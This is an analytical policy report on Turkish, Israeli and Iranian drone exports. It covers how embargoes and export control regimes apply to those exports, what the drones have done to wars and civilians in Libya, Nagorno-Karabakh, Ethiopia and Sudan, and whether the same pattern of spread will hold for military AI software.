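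A fall in deliveries does not by itself show that an embargo works. Breaches of the Libya embargo became less frequent in 2021, according to TRENDS MENA's *Fewer Libya arms embargo breaches but foreign fighters remain*, but the two sides had signed a ceasefire in October 2020. They still had enough weapons from the previous year to sustain another war.

Comparing buyers under embargo with similar buyers elsewhere would provide better evidence. Contracts could show whether Tripoli paid more for a TB2 than the usual $5 million or so, and whether it waited longer for delivery. A count of seizures would be more useful alongside an estimate of the shipments that got through. Investigators would also need to know when companies refused a sale because of an embargo. Panels of Experts mostly find weapons that arrived or nearly arrived, so their reports probably understate how often embargoes prevent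 sales. Company records and interviews with buyers who gave up could reveal such cases.

The ban on Iran's arms exports lapsed in 2023 and returned in 2025, which offers a chance to test whether it works. If it does, Iranian drones should have become more expensive or harder to find since September 2025, especially for buyers whose cargo passes through ports that enforce the ban. But the 2026 war used up Iranian drones, which could also have made them scarce. Researchers would have to separate orders that Iran could not fill from sales that customers or shipping companies refused because of the sanctions.

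## Do export control regimes restrain these sellers?

Export control regimes have restrained American drone sales much more than Turkish, Israeli or Iranian ones. Members of the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement make their own export decisions, whereas a UN embargo is legally binding on every state. The strictest rule on drones also doesn't cover most of the weapons that Turkey, Israel and Iran sell, because their payloads are too small.

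### The 500-kilogram test

The United States and six other countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its main test is therefore how heavy a payload a system can carry and how far. The payload threshold is half a tonne, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. The regime's purpose now also covers chemical and biological weapons.

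The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* divide controlled goods into two categories. Category I covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their main subsystems and the facilities that make them. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. A government may approve one on "rare occasions", if the buyer makes binding promises about use and resale and if the approving government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the weapon. Members may not export Category I production facilities at all.

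Category II includes any other complete drone that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever its payload. Governments judge these sales case by case, as the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The presumption of denial applies only if the seller's government thinks the buyer intends to use the drone to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

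Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) never vote on a sale. An MTCR (2017) handbook leaves licensing to "sovereign national discretion", and there is no penalty for breaking the guidelines. Members can also disagree about how to measure a missile's range. When the Storm Shadow cruise missile was sold to the United Arab Emirates, Britain and France calculated its range at sea level and put it at under 300 kilometres. The United States calculated more than 400 kilometres at altitude and considered the sale a violation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington.

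Such disputes hardly arise for the four best-known weapons in this trade. Baykar's *AKINCI* page lists a payload of 1,500 kilograms and a range of 6,000 kilometres. Its *Bayraktar TB2* page lists 150 kilograms for the smaller TB2 and at least 18 hours in the air, which at 90 knots comes to about 3,000 kilometres. The MTCR measures range by how far the aircraft can fly, so the TB2's radio link, which reaches less than 300 kilometres, does not reduce that figure.

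The test also takes into account that a drone could carry more if it took less fuel. The TB2 holds 300 litres of petrol, according to the Azerbaijani website Bayraktar Tech. That weighs about 220 kilograms. Fuel and payload together come to roughly 370 kilograms, so a TB2 could not carry 500 kilograms over any distance.

Sources differ on the other two weapons, but not by enough to matter. Fenix Insight's *Harop* entry gives the Israeli weapon a 15-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,000 kilometres, while FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* gives it a 23-kilogram warhead. Reed's *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (2026) puts the Shahed's warhead at 40 to 90 kilograms. Binnie's *IRGC confirms specs for Shahed-136 attack UAV* reports that, according to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the whole weapon weighs only 200 kilograms.

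| Weapon | Payload or warhead | Range | MTCR category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akıncı | 1,500 kg | 6,000 km | I |
| Bayraktar TB2 | 150 kg | about 3,000 km | II |
| Shahed-136 | 40–90 kg | 1,000–2,500 km | II |
| Harop | 15–23 kg | about 1,000 km | II |

Baykar's new K2, with a 200-kilogram payload, would also be in Category II. Light guided munitions have made the payload threshold a poor guide to what a drone can do in a conventional war. Péria-Peigné (2023) notes in *TB2 Bayraktar* that the TB2 makes up for its small payload with munitions from Turkey's Roketsan, some first designed for helicopters.

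The Missile Technology Control Regime's ban on exporting factories doesn't apply to Category II systems such as the Shahed drone. Iran, which isn't a member, sold Russia the drawings, source code and kits for thousands of Shaheds. As a member, Iran would have been expected to examine the technology as strictly as the drone itself, but it could still have approved the sale.

### The Akıncı exports

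The Akıncı can carry three times the Category I payload threshold and fly 20 times the range threshold. As a member, Turkey is expected to refuse to export it except in rare cases. Daily Sabah reported that Baykar nevertheless signed a first export contract, with deliveries due in 2023, and the company now describes the drone as "deployed by multiple nations". Turkey could argue that each sale was a rare exception, but it doesn't publish the promises it gets from buyers, so outsiders can't tell whether the sales met the conditions for one.

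The Saudi contract of July 2023 is harder to reconcile with the guidelines. Defence Industry Europe's *Saudi companies sign agreements with Turkish defence industry for Akinci drones* reports that up to 70 per cent of the drones may be produced in Saudi Arabia, including final assembly. Under the plan Janes describes, Saudi companies would build all the airframe structures and electrical systems. If Turkey supplies the equipment to produce them, it will violate the guidelines' only absolute ban. It may not have done so yet. In a later report on 76 Saudi personnel who had trained at Baykar, Janes noted that nobody had confirmed any deliveries.

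These sales have attracted surprisingly little attention as a possible MTCR issue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones, but doesn't mention Turkey. An Emirati official denied this in 2018. By Baykar's own figures, Turkey has exported Category I drones too.

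### Who belongs to what

Turkey was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 and joined the MTCR in 1997, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Arms Control and Disarmament* page. Some press reports wrongly place it outside the MTCR. The table adds the United States and China for comparison.

| State | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
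| Turkey | member | member | signed, not ratified |
| Israel | outside, but follows the guidelines | outside | signed, not ratified |
| Iran | outside | outside | not signed |
| United States | member | member | signed, but no longer intends to join |
| China | outside, but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines | outside | party |

Israel's position is the least formal. The *Membership* page of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) lists four official "adherents", states that have formally committed to the guidelines without joining: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Israel is not among them but applies the guidelines on its own initiative. An Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group once praised Israel for "implementing all MTCR guidelines", though the news agency JTA, which quoted him, wrote only of "some principles".

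Wassenaar requires less of its members than the MTCR does. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), members report to one another twice a year on arms deliveries to non-members and on dual-use goods they have supplied or refused. The Arms Control Association notes that they cannot veto each other's exports, unlike members of Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor. Turkey's partners may therefore learn about a drone sale to Africa through Wassenaar, but they cannot use it to block the sale.

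Of the three, only the Arms Trade Treaty is legally binding. Its parties must refuse an export if there is an overriding risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. They must also act against diversion and report each year on their arms exports and imports. A state that has only signed has none of these duties. In *Israel must ratify the Arms Trade Treaty*, Gher complains that Israel signed at the last possible moment before the treaty took effect in December 2014, which he thinks gave it rights without obligations.

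Of the 50 largest arms exporters, 33 are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) and another 11 have signed it, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Status of Participation*. But many drone buyers are outside the treaty. The Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page lists Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Morocco, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Sudan among the states that have not signed. Mali and Niger are parties, but that doesn't oblige Turkey, which is not a party, to assess what it sells them.

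### No control entry for weapons that choose targets

None of the three sets of rules treats a weapon more strictly because it can choose its own targets. The MTCR sorts drones mainly by range and payload. The Arms Trade Treaty covers broad classes such as combat aircraft and missiles. Wassenaar's munitions list covers drones designed for military use, whatever their software does, and its dual-use controls depend largely on whether a drone can fly beyond its operator's sight and for how long.

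The closest thing to an exception is an MTCR entry for drones that can spray aerosols, which members fear could spread chemical or biological agents. The entry mentions autonomous flight control, but it also covers drones that a pilot steers from beyond visual range. It concerns navigation, the lowest step on the four-step scale of autonomy.

A Kargu-2 that waits for an operator's approval therefore has the same export status as one that attacks without it. A supplier could remove the approval step in a software update without moving the weapon into a stricter category. States could write a new entry using the definition that the CCW experts adopted in September 2026, but the MTCR and Wassenaar work by consensus, and Russia and the United States belong to both, so either could block it. Licensing officers would also need to inspect the software, and Turkey has opposed any duty to share source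 code.

### Who approves a sale

In Turkey, several agencies review exports through a long-established process coordinated by the foreign and defence ministries, according to *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports* (Coşkun 2022, Carnegie Endowment). Coşkun found no published code of conduct for drone sales and no annual report, so the humanitarian criteria that Turkish officials described to Crisis Group are hard to check. He recommended publishing both, along with a record of completed sales, and giving parliament more oversight. He also warned against political interference in the process, which is a concern because the president's son-in-law runs the main exporter.

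Turkey has at times denied any responsibility for its drones after delivery. When Ukraine used a TB2 against a howitzer in October 2021, the Turkish foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, said the drones belonged to Ukraine once sold and could not be called Turkish weapons. Coşkun replies that Turkey has for years blamed its allies when their weapons reached the PKK. The minister's argument also fits poorly with the MTCR guidelines, which make a government responsible for the end use of any Category I export it approves. The TB2 is in Category II, so that rule didn't apply to the sale to Ukraine, but it should apply to every Akıncı exported.

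Israel's procedure is stricter on paper. Under its 2007 export law, a company generally needs one licence from the defence ministry to market a weapon abroad and another to ship it. The defence ministry consults the foreign ministry and considers security, foreign relations and Israel's international commitments. It publishes yearly export totals by region and type of product, but doesn't list what each buyer bought.

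The defence ministry also promotes the exports it licenses, and it has recently been making them easier. JNS's *Israel defense exports hit record $19.2 billion in 2025* reports that the ministry's director general, Amir Baram, credited the record sales partly to a "deep reform" to "reduce regulation and open new markets". It is unclear from his statement which controls the ministry relaxed or whether those controls applied to drones. About $10 billion of the sales were deals between governments, in which the Israeli state is a party to the contract it would otherwise be checking.

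### How the United States loosened its rules

In 2017 and 2018 the United States proposed that the MTCR treat slower drones more leniently, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* records that two years of talks produced no agreement. The United States then changed its own practice in stages.

1. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Applications to export such drones went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Predator, the Reaper and the much larger Global Hawk are all slow enough to qualify.
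2. In January 2025 the Biden administration, which had kept the 2020 policy, allowed more flexible readings of Category I but still excluded production facilities and technology.
3. In September 2025 the second Trump administration began to review drone exports as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Officials still consider human rights, regional stability and the risk of diversion. National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) adds that the list of controlled weapons stayed the same, and that it was unclear how the change would affect loitering munitions.
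4. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased controls on commercial drones, after an interim rule in January. It raised the endurance at which national security controls apply from 30 minutes to three hours.

The August rule is the least relevant to armed drones. The law firm Steptoe says that drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more remain under missile-technology controls, and that stricter controls still apply to short-endurance drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. The government wanted to stop adversaries from buying cheap drones and stripping them for these parts. The rule also keeps licence requirements for certain military users.

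### Realism about supply, or a weaker norm?

Defenders of these changes say that the old reading of the MTCR disadvantaged only the countries that followed it. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) notes that Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all bought Chinese drones, and that some later arranged joint production with China. On this account, the United States gave up a restraint that had already failed. Dent and Rumley still want the United States to agree on strict non-proliferation terms with buyers and to monitor what they do.

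Critics feared that other exporters would follow the American example. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center as saying that the 2020 decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify one for conventionally armed missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers consider the regime's standards effective, so weakening them could remove a working restraint on exports.

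The Akıncı gives some support to both sides. Its top speed is 240 knots, about 445 kilometres an hour, so Turkey could treat it as Category II under the American reading of 2020, which makes it awkward for the United States to object to the sales. But the drone had already flown in 2019, before that reading, and Baykar would very probably have looked for foreign buyers anyway. The Saudi production plan goes further than the American precedent, since the United States still ruled out exporting the factories in both 2020 and January 2025.

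Stohl also argued that the American changes would not win markets from China or Israel, because demand was moving to smaller drones that the MTCR's Category I doesn't cover. If so, the regime was not the main obstacle to American sales and did little to restrain other countries' sales.

### What have the regimes prevented?

Export control regimes have most clearly restrained American exports. Dent and Rumley note that the United States historically sold its Reaper drone only to selected NATO members and other close allies. It turned down Saudi and Emirati requests for large drones, but both countries bought armed drones elsewhere.

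Even these refusals cannot all be attributed to the MTCR. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that the enemy would obtain advanced technology. CNAS found that American armed-drone exports remained rare after the 2020 change, which suggests officials had other reasons to refuse.

There is much less evidence that the MTCR has restrained Turkey, Israel or Iran. There is no publicly known case of Turkey refusing a drone sale because of it. The evidence is better for Israel, where Israel Aerospace Industries has marketed an export version of its large Heron TP with the payload cut to 450 kilograms, just under the threshold. This version is still a capable drone, but it has less room for weapons and sensors. The regime affected Iran mainly through the Security Council's restrictions on missile technology, which used a version of the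 MTCR's list and expired in 2023.

A proper test of the rules would compare what buyers received with what they would have received without them. The most useful evidence would be records of the sales that governments refused, which MTCR members share with one another but don't publish. With the dates and reasons for these refusals, researchers could check whether each buyer went elsewhere, how long that took, and whether the substitute was worse. They could also check whether many designs, like the export Heron, fall just short of the 500-kilogram payload threshold, which would show that manufacturers take it seriously.

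Reuters reported that the American policy change of 2025 would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which would provide another test of the old policy's effect. If the Saudis then bought fewer Akıncıs or Chinese drones, it would suggest that the old policy had been sending customers to those sellers. If they bought all three, the old policy had probably been limiting the total number of drones sold.

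Refusing to export weapons can help create a new exporter, as it did in Turkey, so researchers would need to follow the results of a refusal for decades. The German research institute SWP (2024) counts the American embargo of the 1970s and German export limits in 1992 among the triggers for Turkey's arms industry.

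## What have the exports done to wars and civilians?

Whether drone exports are worth limiting depends on how much difference the drones make in war. Imported drones have helped change the course of several wars since 2020, almost always in combination with other weapons. In Sudan, drones of various origins now cause most of the civilian deaths that the UN can confirm.

### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

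The TB2 drone failed in Libya in 2019 but succeeded there in 2020. In June 2019 air strikes destroyed two of the Tripoli government's TB2s at their base in Misrata, and Haftar's side shot down a third, according to Binnie's *Turkish UAVs suffer high attrition in Libya*. By the end of the year neither side could make much progress.

Turkey then added a great deal besides drones, as the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya described in its 2021 report:

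- Frigates off the coast and Hawk missiles at the airports kept Haftar's aircraft away, so Turkey could land more equipment unchallenged.
- A jamming system called Koral neutralised his drones.
- Turkish advisers helped the government's forces plan in phases and react faster than their opponents.
- Howitzers and rocket launchers hit his ageing tanks and artillery, while TB2s watched the battlefield.

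The Panel called Turkish technology "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat in western Libya, referring to the whole package of drones, air defence, jamming and advice. It added that his troops lacked the training and motivation to defend themselves against it. Tripoli had already flown TB2 drones for months without breaking the stalemate, so the other three probably broke it. The advantage didn't last long. Russian combat aircraft arrived in May 2020, and the war settled into a new stand-off.

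Drones more plausibly decided the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which Azerbaijan won in about six weeks in the autumn of 2020. Soliman (2022), in *Drones are re-engineering the geopolitics of the Middle East*, credits Azerbaijan's Turkish- and Israeli-made drones with breaking a long stalemate. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, write that TB2s destroyed $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Azerbaijan also turned Soviet-era crop dusters into drones and used them as bait. Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their air defences to deal with these drones.

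*The drone revolution?* summarises an early assessment by the analyst Joël Postma, who thought drones were "not the single decisive factor" because they cannot hold territory. Infantry still had to take the ground, but that would have been much harder if the drones had not destroyed tanks and air defences.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia bought drones from the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Iran in late 2021, when forces from the northern region of Tigray were advancing on the capital. Goxho's brief for the Egmont Institute cites 51 suspicious cargo flights that September and October, 45 from the Emirates and six from Iran. Turkish arms exports to Ethiopia rose from almost nothing to $60 million in 2021. The government stopped the advance, though it is unclear which supplier's drones contributed most.

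On 7 January 2022 a Turkish-made drone bombed a school compound in Dedebit where displaced people were sleeping, and killed at least 57 civilians. The Ethiopian government kept its drones after the war in Tigray ended and used them against a new insurgency in the Amhara region. Suppliers can't easily prevent this kind of reuse. Strikes in Amhara have killed at least 669 people since 2023, according to the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), which compiles reports of political violence. The Ethiopian military denies targeting civilians.

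The analyst Zecharias Zelalem, quoted in ADF's *African Militaries' Growing Drone Use Takes a Heavy Toll on Civilians* (2025), thinks cheap drones can make governments more confident of victory and less willing to negotiate. The evidence from Ethiopia is mixed. The government signed a peace agreement with Tigray's leaders in November 2022, about a year after the drones arrived, though the drones may have delayed it or improved its terms for the government.

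### Sudan

*The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025) argues that larger armed drones give one side a clear strategic advantage only when the enemy has no drones and cannot shoot them down, fights in the open, and has little cover from the terrain. Chad comes closest to meeting these conditions, because rebels there attack in columns across open desert. In Mali, where insurgents move in small groups and hide among civilians, two years of TB2 drone strikes had little effect on the balance of power.

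Sudan's army had the advantage in drones at first, with 373 recorded strikes up to January 2025 compared with 31 by the paramilitary RSF. After losing the city of Wad Madani that month, the RSF's leader blamed the army's Iranian drones. Kurtz and colleagues expected the RSF to keep struggling against the army's air power unless it obtained better air defences.

In October 2025, however, the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, in an offensive supported by drones. The Arab Center Washington DC identifies these as Chinese-made CH-95s or FH-95s. Kurtz and colleagues had already noted three FH-95s, not yet in use, at an RSF airfield. Their forecast was too pessimistic about the RSF's prospects, but the outcome fits their theory, since the army no longer had such an advantage in access to drones. The RSF had also besieged the city for many months, so drones were not the only reason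 it fell.

The RSF has no air force, so drones have let it attack places it could not otherwise reach. Between 20 October and 4 November 2026 it carried out 29 strikes on power and fuel facilities across 11 states, according to a UN release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The resulting blackouts interrupted dialysis and surgery far from the front.

The army's side has most of the known Turkish and Iranian drones in this war, which are TB2s and Mohajer-6s. Most of the RSF drone models that investigators have identified are Chinese, so stricter Turkish and Iranian export policies would have done little to disarm the RSF.

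### Iran's own use in 2026

Iran's drone campaign in the Gulf showed customers what such weapons can do against rich and well-defended states, though it was not an export. On 10 March 2026 a drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi. The state oil company shut the refinery there as a precaution, which stopped far more production than the drone could have destroyed. The refinery can process 922,000 barrels a day.

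The Arab Center says that Iranian drones also hit tankers in the Strait of Hormuz and effectively halted all transit. It argues that this gave Iran the leverage to win favourable terms in a memorandum with the United States on 17 June. It is hard to judge how much the drones contributed, because Iran was also firing missiles, and the threat of either weapon could have led shipowners to keep tankers in port. The Arab Center itself credits Iran's stocks of both with letting it outlast the American strikes.

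### Have drones revolutionised war?

Antonio Calcara and colleagues, including Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones don't make attacking much easier because they have no great advantage over modern air defences. Many sceptics also draw on the military scholar Stephen Biddle, who holds that armies survive new kinds of firepower as they have since the First World War, by dispersing, hiding and combining different weapons.

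Libya supports the sceptics, since the TB2 achieved little there until Turkey had dealt with the enemy's aircraft and air defences. Ukraine is harder for them to explain. Goxho reports that drones now inflict about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties, and that Russian soldiers advance in twos and threes to avoid being seen. That is a much bigger change than most readers of the sceptics' article would have expected. But Biddle's theory predicts such dispersal, and drones have not brought either side victory.

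Air defence can work well in each engagement and still fail to protect an economy. In the Gulf, defenders shot down most of Iran's drones, but the few that got through disrupted oil production, and the interceptors cost far more than the drones.

*The drone revolution?* proposes that drones matter less in wars between well-equipped states, where many other technologies compete with them, and more in civil wars and foreign interventions. Sudan fits this quite well, but even there, drones have changed who can attack what and have not produced a winner. Brendon Cannon, who studies drone use in sub-Saharan Africa, reaches a similar conclusion in allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, the full title of which includes the phrase "rarely deliver victory".

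### Do drones make wars longer?

Schwartz, Chin and Bartos give three reasons to think so. Cheap drones make rebellion more feasible, they let foreign states intervene without risking their own soldiers, and constant surveillance makes it harder for either side to advance.

In Small Wars Journal's *Sabotage from Afar* (2026), Zaid Al-Ali, who has supported peace negotiations in the Middle East and North Africa, argues that drones can also make wars harder to end through negotiation. Mediators often wait for a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which both sides see that they cannot win and can no longer bear to keep fighting. Drones reduce an army's casualties, so a stalemate may not hurt its leaders enough to make them compromise. Foreign backers that never admit their involvement have even less reason to negotiate.

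Defenders of drone sales credit drones with saving the governments of Tripoli in 2020, Ethiopia in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022. These cases are consistent with the claim that drones prolong wars, because governments that would have lost quickly were able to fight on. Few people wish that Ukraine had lost sooner, and whether a longer war was the better result in each case depends on what defeat would have meant.

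Nagorno-Karabakh is the best evidence that drones can shorten a war, and Schwartz, Chin and Bartos accept it as an exception. Armenia could not adequately counter Azerbaijan's drones, whereas in Sudan both sides found suppliers and the war went on. If that is the main reason Sudan's war has lasted longer, the spread of drones should make short wars rarer, because each new seller makes it easier for the losing side to catch up.

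### What the statistics can tell

States at war buy more drones, so simply comparing wars with and without drones would be misleading. Ethiopia, for example, bought drones because it was losing. Even if drones had no effect, they would appear most often in long and bloody wars.

*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive?* addresses part of this problem. It compares terrorism in the 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019, before and after each acquired them, and allows for changes that affected all countries in the same year. In *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), who also co-wrote the first study, estimate the effect at about six fewer attacks and 31 fewer deaths a year, reductions of 35 and 75 per cent. They controlled for civil war, income, type of government, American aid and terrorism in neighbouring countries.

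The study expresses more confidence that terrorism fell than in its estimate of how much, because that estimate varies with the statistical model. Governments may also buy drones when terrorism is at its worst. In that case, terrorism would probably have fallen somewhat even without drones, and the study would overstate their effect.

Research on American strikes in Pakistan is less favourable to drones. *The drawbacks of drones* found that strikes which killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. *The drone revolution?* also describes work by Anouk Rigterink, who compared strikes that hit with strikes that missed and found more terrorism in the six months after a hit than after a miss. This comparison largely avoids the problem of who buys drones, because luck plays a large part in whether a missile hits. The Pakistani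 results may still be consistent with those from 18 countries, since one strike may provoke revenge for months even if owning drones reduces terrorism over several years.

*The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis on small states from 2000 to 2020, found no direct link between owning armed drones and the number of conflicts a state was involved in.

All this research measures terrorism or involvement in conflict, not how long wars last or how many civilians die in them. A better test would use delivery delays unrelated to the war. If a factory backlog determined when each buyer received its drones, researchers could compare buyers that were still waiting with similar buyers that already had theirs.

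### Counting the civilians

The Arab Center's figure of at least 1,000 civilians killed by drones in Sudan in five months comes from a statement by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, which Magdy (2026) reported in *Drone strikes have killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan this year*. The figure falls between two others from his office, one from March (UN Human Rights Office, 2026) and one from the November release. The three periods overlap, so the figures should not be added. *Death on Delivery*, by Drone Wars UK, is the main count covering several countries.

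| Place and period | Killed by drones | Source of count | Who and what it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1 January–15 March 2026 | over 500 | UN Human Rights Office | civilians, from information it received |
| Sudan, January–May 2026 | over 1,000 | UN Human Rights Office | civilians |
| Sudan, January–October 2026 | over 1,630 | UN Human Rights Office | civilians, confirmed deaths only |
| Sudan, April 2023–early 2026 | at least 2,200 | ACLED | fighters as well as civilians |
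| Six African states, November 2021–November 2024 | at least 943 | Drone Wars UK | civilians, larger armed drones only |

These figures are all minimums. Ethiopia accounts for nearly 500 of the deaths in the Drone Wars UK count, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. Five of the six states in that count had TB2s, but several also had Chinese or Iranian drones, so the total cannot be attributed to Turkey. The UN figures for Sudan do not break down deaths by make of drone.

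Drones caused 73 per cent of the civilian deaths that the UN confirmed in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026. In the first half of the year, the UN documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. Both sides are responsible. The UN human rights office received reports that army drones killed at least 57 civilians, 15 of them children, on two days in February.

Some of these people might have died even without drones. The army has warplanes, and up to early 2025 Sudan had seen more than three times as many conventional air strikes as drone strikes. An army drone strike may therefore replace a less accurate bombing. The RSF had no such alternative for striking cities beyond the range of its artillery, so its long-range drones have probably added more to the total harm than the army's have.

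### Cheapness, numbers and autonomy

The harm in these wars comes mostly from the number of drones and from the people who choose the targets. Nobody has shown that software chose the markets in Sudan or the school in Dedebit as targets. Al-Ali claims that many models can operate fully autonomously, which goes well beyond the evidence for most exported weapons. But he also attributes their impact mainly to low cost, easy transfer and long range.

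Drones caused just under 2 per cent of battle deaths worldwide in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity. Just Security's *Drones Are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025) reports that recorded drone attacks rose from about 4,500 that year to 19,700 in 2024. Widespread drone use also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the government, the M23 rebels and private contractors all fly drones. Lauren Spink, a specialist in protecting civilians, says in ICRC's *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror* that this makes it harder to tell who harmed a civilian.

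Autonomy could add other kinds of harm if software misidentified targets or let a force launch more drones than its crews could supervise. Requiring a person to approve each attack would address those dangers, but it would have prevented few of the deaths counted here, because people were already choosing the targets.

Limits on supply could have prevented more civilian deaths, but the risks of refusing a sale depend on the buyer. Refusing long-range drones to the RSF would have denied it a weapon it would have struggled to replace, without exposing a recognised government to defeat. Refusing them to Ethiopia in 2021 might have spared the people killed in Dedebit, but it could also have let the Tigrayan forces reach Addis Ababa.

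## Does the pattern carry over to more capable military AI?

Drones spread beyond great-power control for five main reasons: many of the parts are cheap, the parts also have civilian uses, engineers can copy the designs, the sellers have their own motives, and the strictest export rules do not cover most of the weapons.

Whether military AI will spread in the same way depends on the kind of AI. Recognition software finds targets in the camera's picture and runs on an edge computer, a small processor carried on the weapon. Decision-support systems propose targets to commanders. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can help plan operations, break into computer networks or direct many drones at once.

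| Reason drones spread | Recognition software | Decision-support systems | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap parts | yes, a few hundred dollars per weapon | partly: ordinary servers, but costly surveillance | no for training, partly for running a finished model |
| Civilian uses | yes | yes | yes |
| Copyable designs | yes | the software, but not the data | only once someone publishes or steals the model |
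| Sellers with their own motives | yes | yes | mainly American and Chinese companies |
| Rules that miss the weapon | yes | yes | partly |

Recognition software resembles drones in every respect, and frontier models resemble them least.

### Recognition software and "The LLM Mirage"

American AI policy has mostly tried to control large models and the chips that train them. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that these controls miss the AI that armies already put in weapons. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, singled out models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Ukrainian army uses models with millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They run on Jetson Orin computers, which have about a fourteenth of the power of an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

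Copying such a model takes almost no effort. A network with ten million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so an engineer could send it over a phone connection. Good training pictures are harder to get, because the software has to recognise enemy vehicles from the air, in bad weather and under camouflage. An army at war collects them with its own drones, which probably gives Russia and Ukraine an advantage over most exporters. Gupta and Reddie's other example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

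Companies in middle powers already sell military AI software. According to IISS, the Israeli company Axon Vision offers a system that recognises targets, tracks several at once and detects movement in video. A company that sells such software separately from the weapon could supply a buyer who got its drones elsewhere.

In principle, the United States has strong control over the hardware. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian uncrewed systems, and American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. China supplied less than 9 per cent of the total. But the components were mostly ordinary commercial parts, and they reached Russia despite sanctions. Controls strict enough to stop them would also affect companies that make farm robots and security cameras.

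Gupta and Reddie want governments to test what a system can do, regardless of its size. They would count a system as weaponised if someone intends to use it to cause harm or if it can already cause harm. A test of recognition software might measure how many targets it finds when its sensors are damaged or the enemy is jamming it. If a dangerous capability appeared on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would lower its thresholds to cover them.

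Gupta and Reddie are right about recognition software, but their remedy has two problems. Developers in Russia or Iran would not submit their software for testing. Their definition leaves out civilian models that would need substantial retraining, such as crop-monitoring models, yet retraining a small recognition model is cheap if the developer has the pictures. Their criticism of compute thresholds is also less convincing for cyber operations, where the largest models have been the most capable, though they don't claim that computing power is irrelevant.

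### Decision-support systems

Press reports cited by IISS describe two other Israeli programmes in the Gaza war besides Lavender, which listed suspected fighters. Gospel picked out buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracked mobile phones.

1. It gathers phone data, drone video and other intelligence.
2. It compares each person or building with examples that analysts have already labelled, and gives each a score.
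3. It lists those above a chosen score.
4. An officer approves or rejects each proposal, and a drone, aircraft or artillery unit carries out the attack.

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. They said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers were right, thousands of people were marked wrongly.

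The software is easier to copy than the surveillance it relies on. Israel has years of phone and video records from Gaza, and a buyer without comparable records would find the software much less useful. But an exporter can also sell surveillance equipment, just as Turkish companies supply training and spare parts with their drones.

There is much less public evidence of trade in these systems than in drones. The press reports concern Israel's own use, so they don't show whether it has sold any of the three programmes. In 2025, the American company Palantir sold NATO a version of the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes contractors' software that assigns tasks to drones and recommends attacks to soldiers. Exports of such software would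 be hard to count, because it leaves no wreckage and doesn't show up in satellite images.

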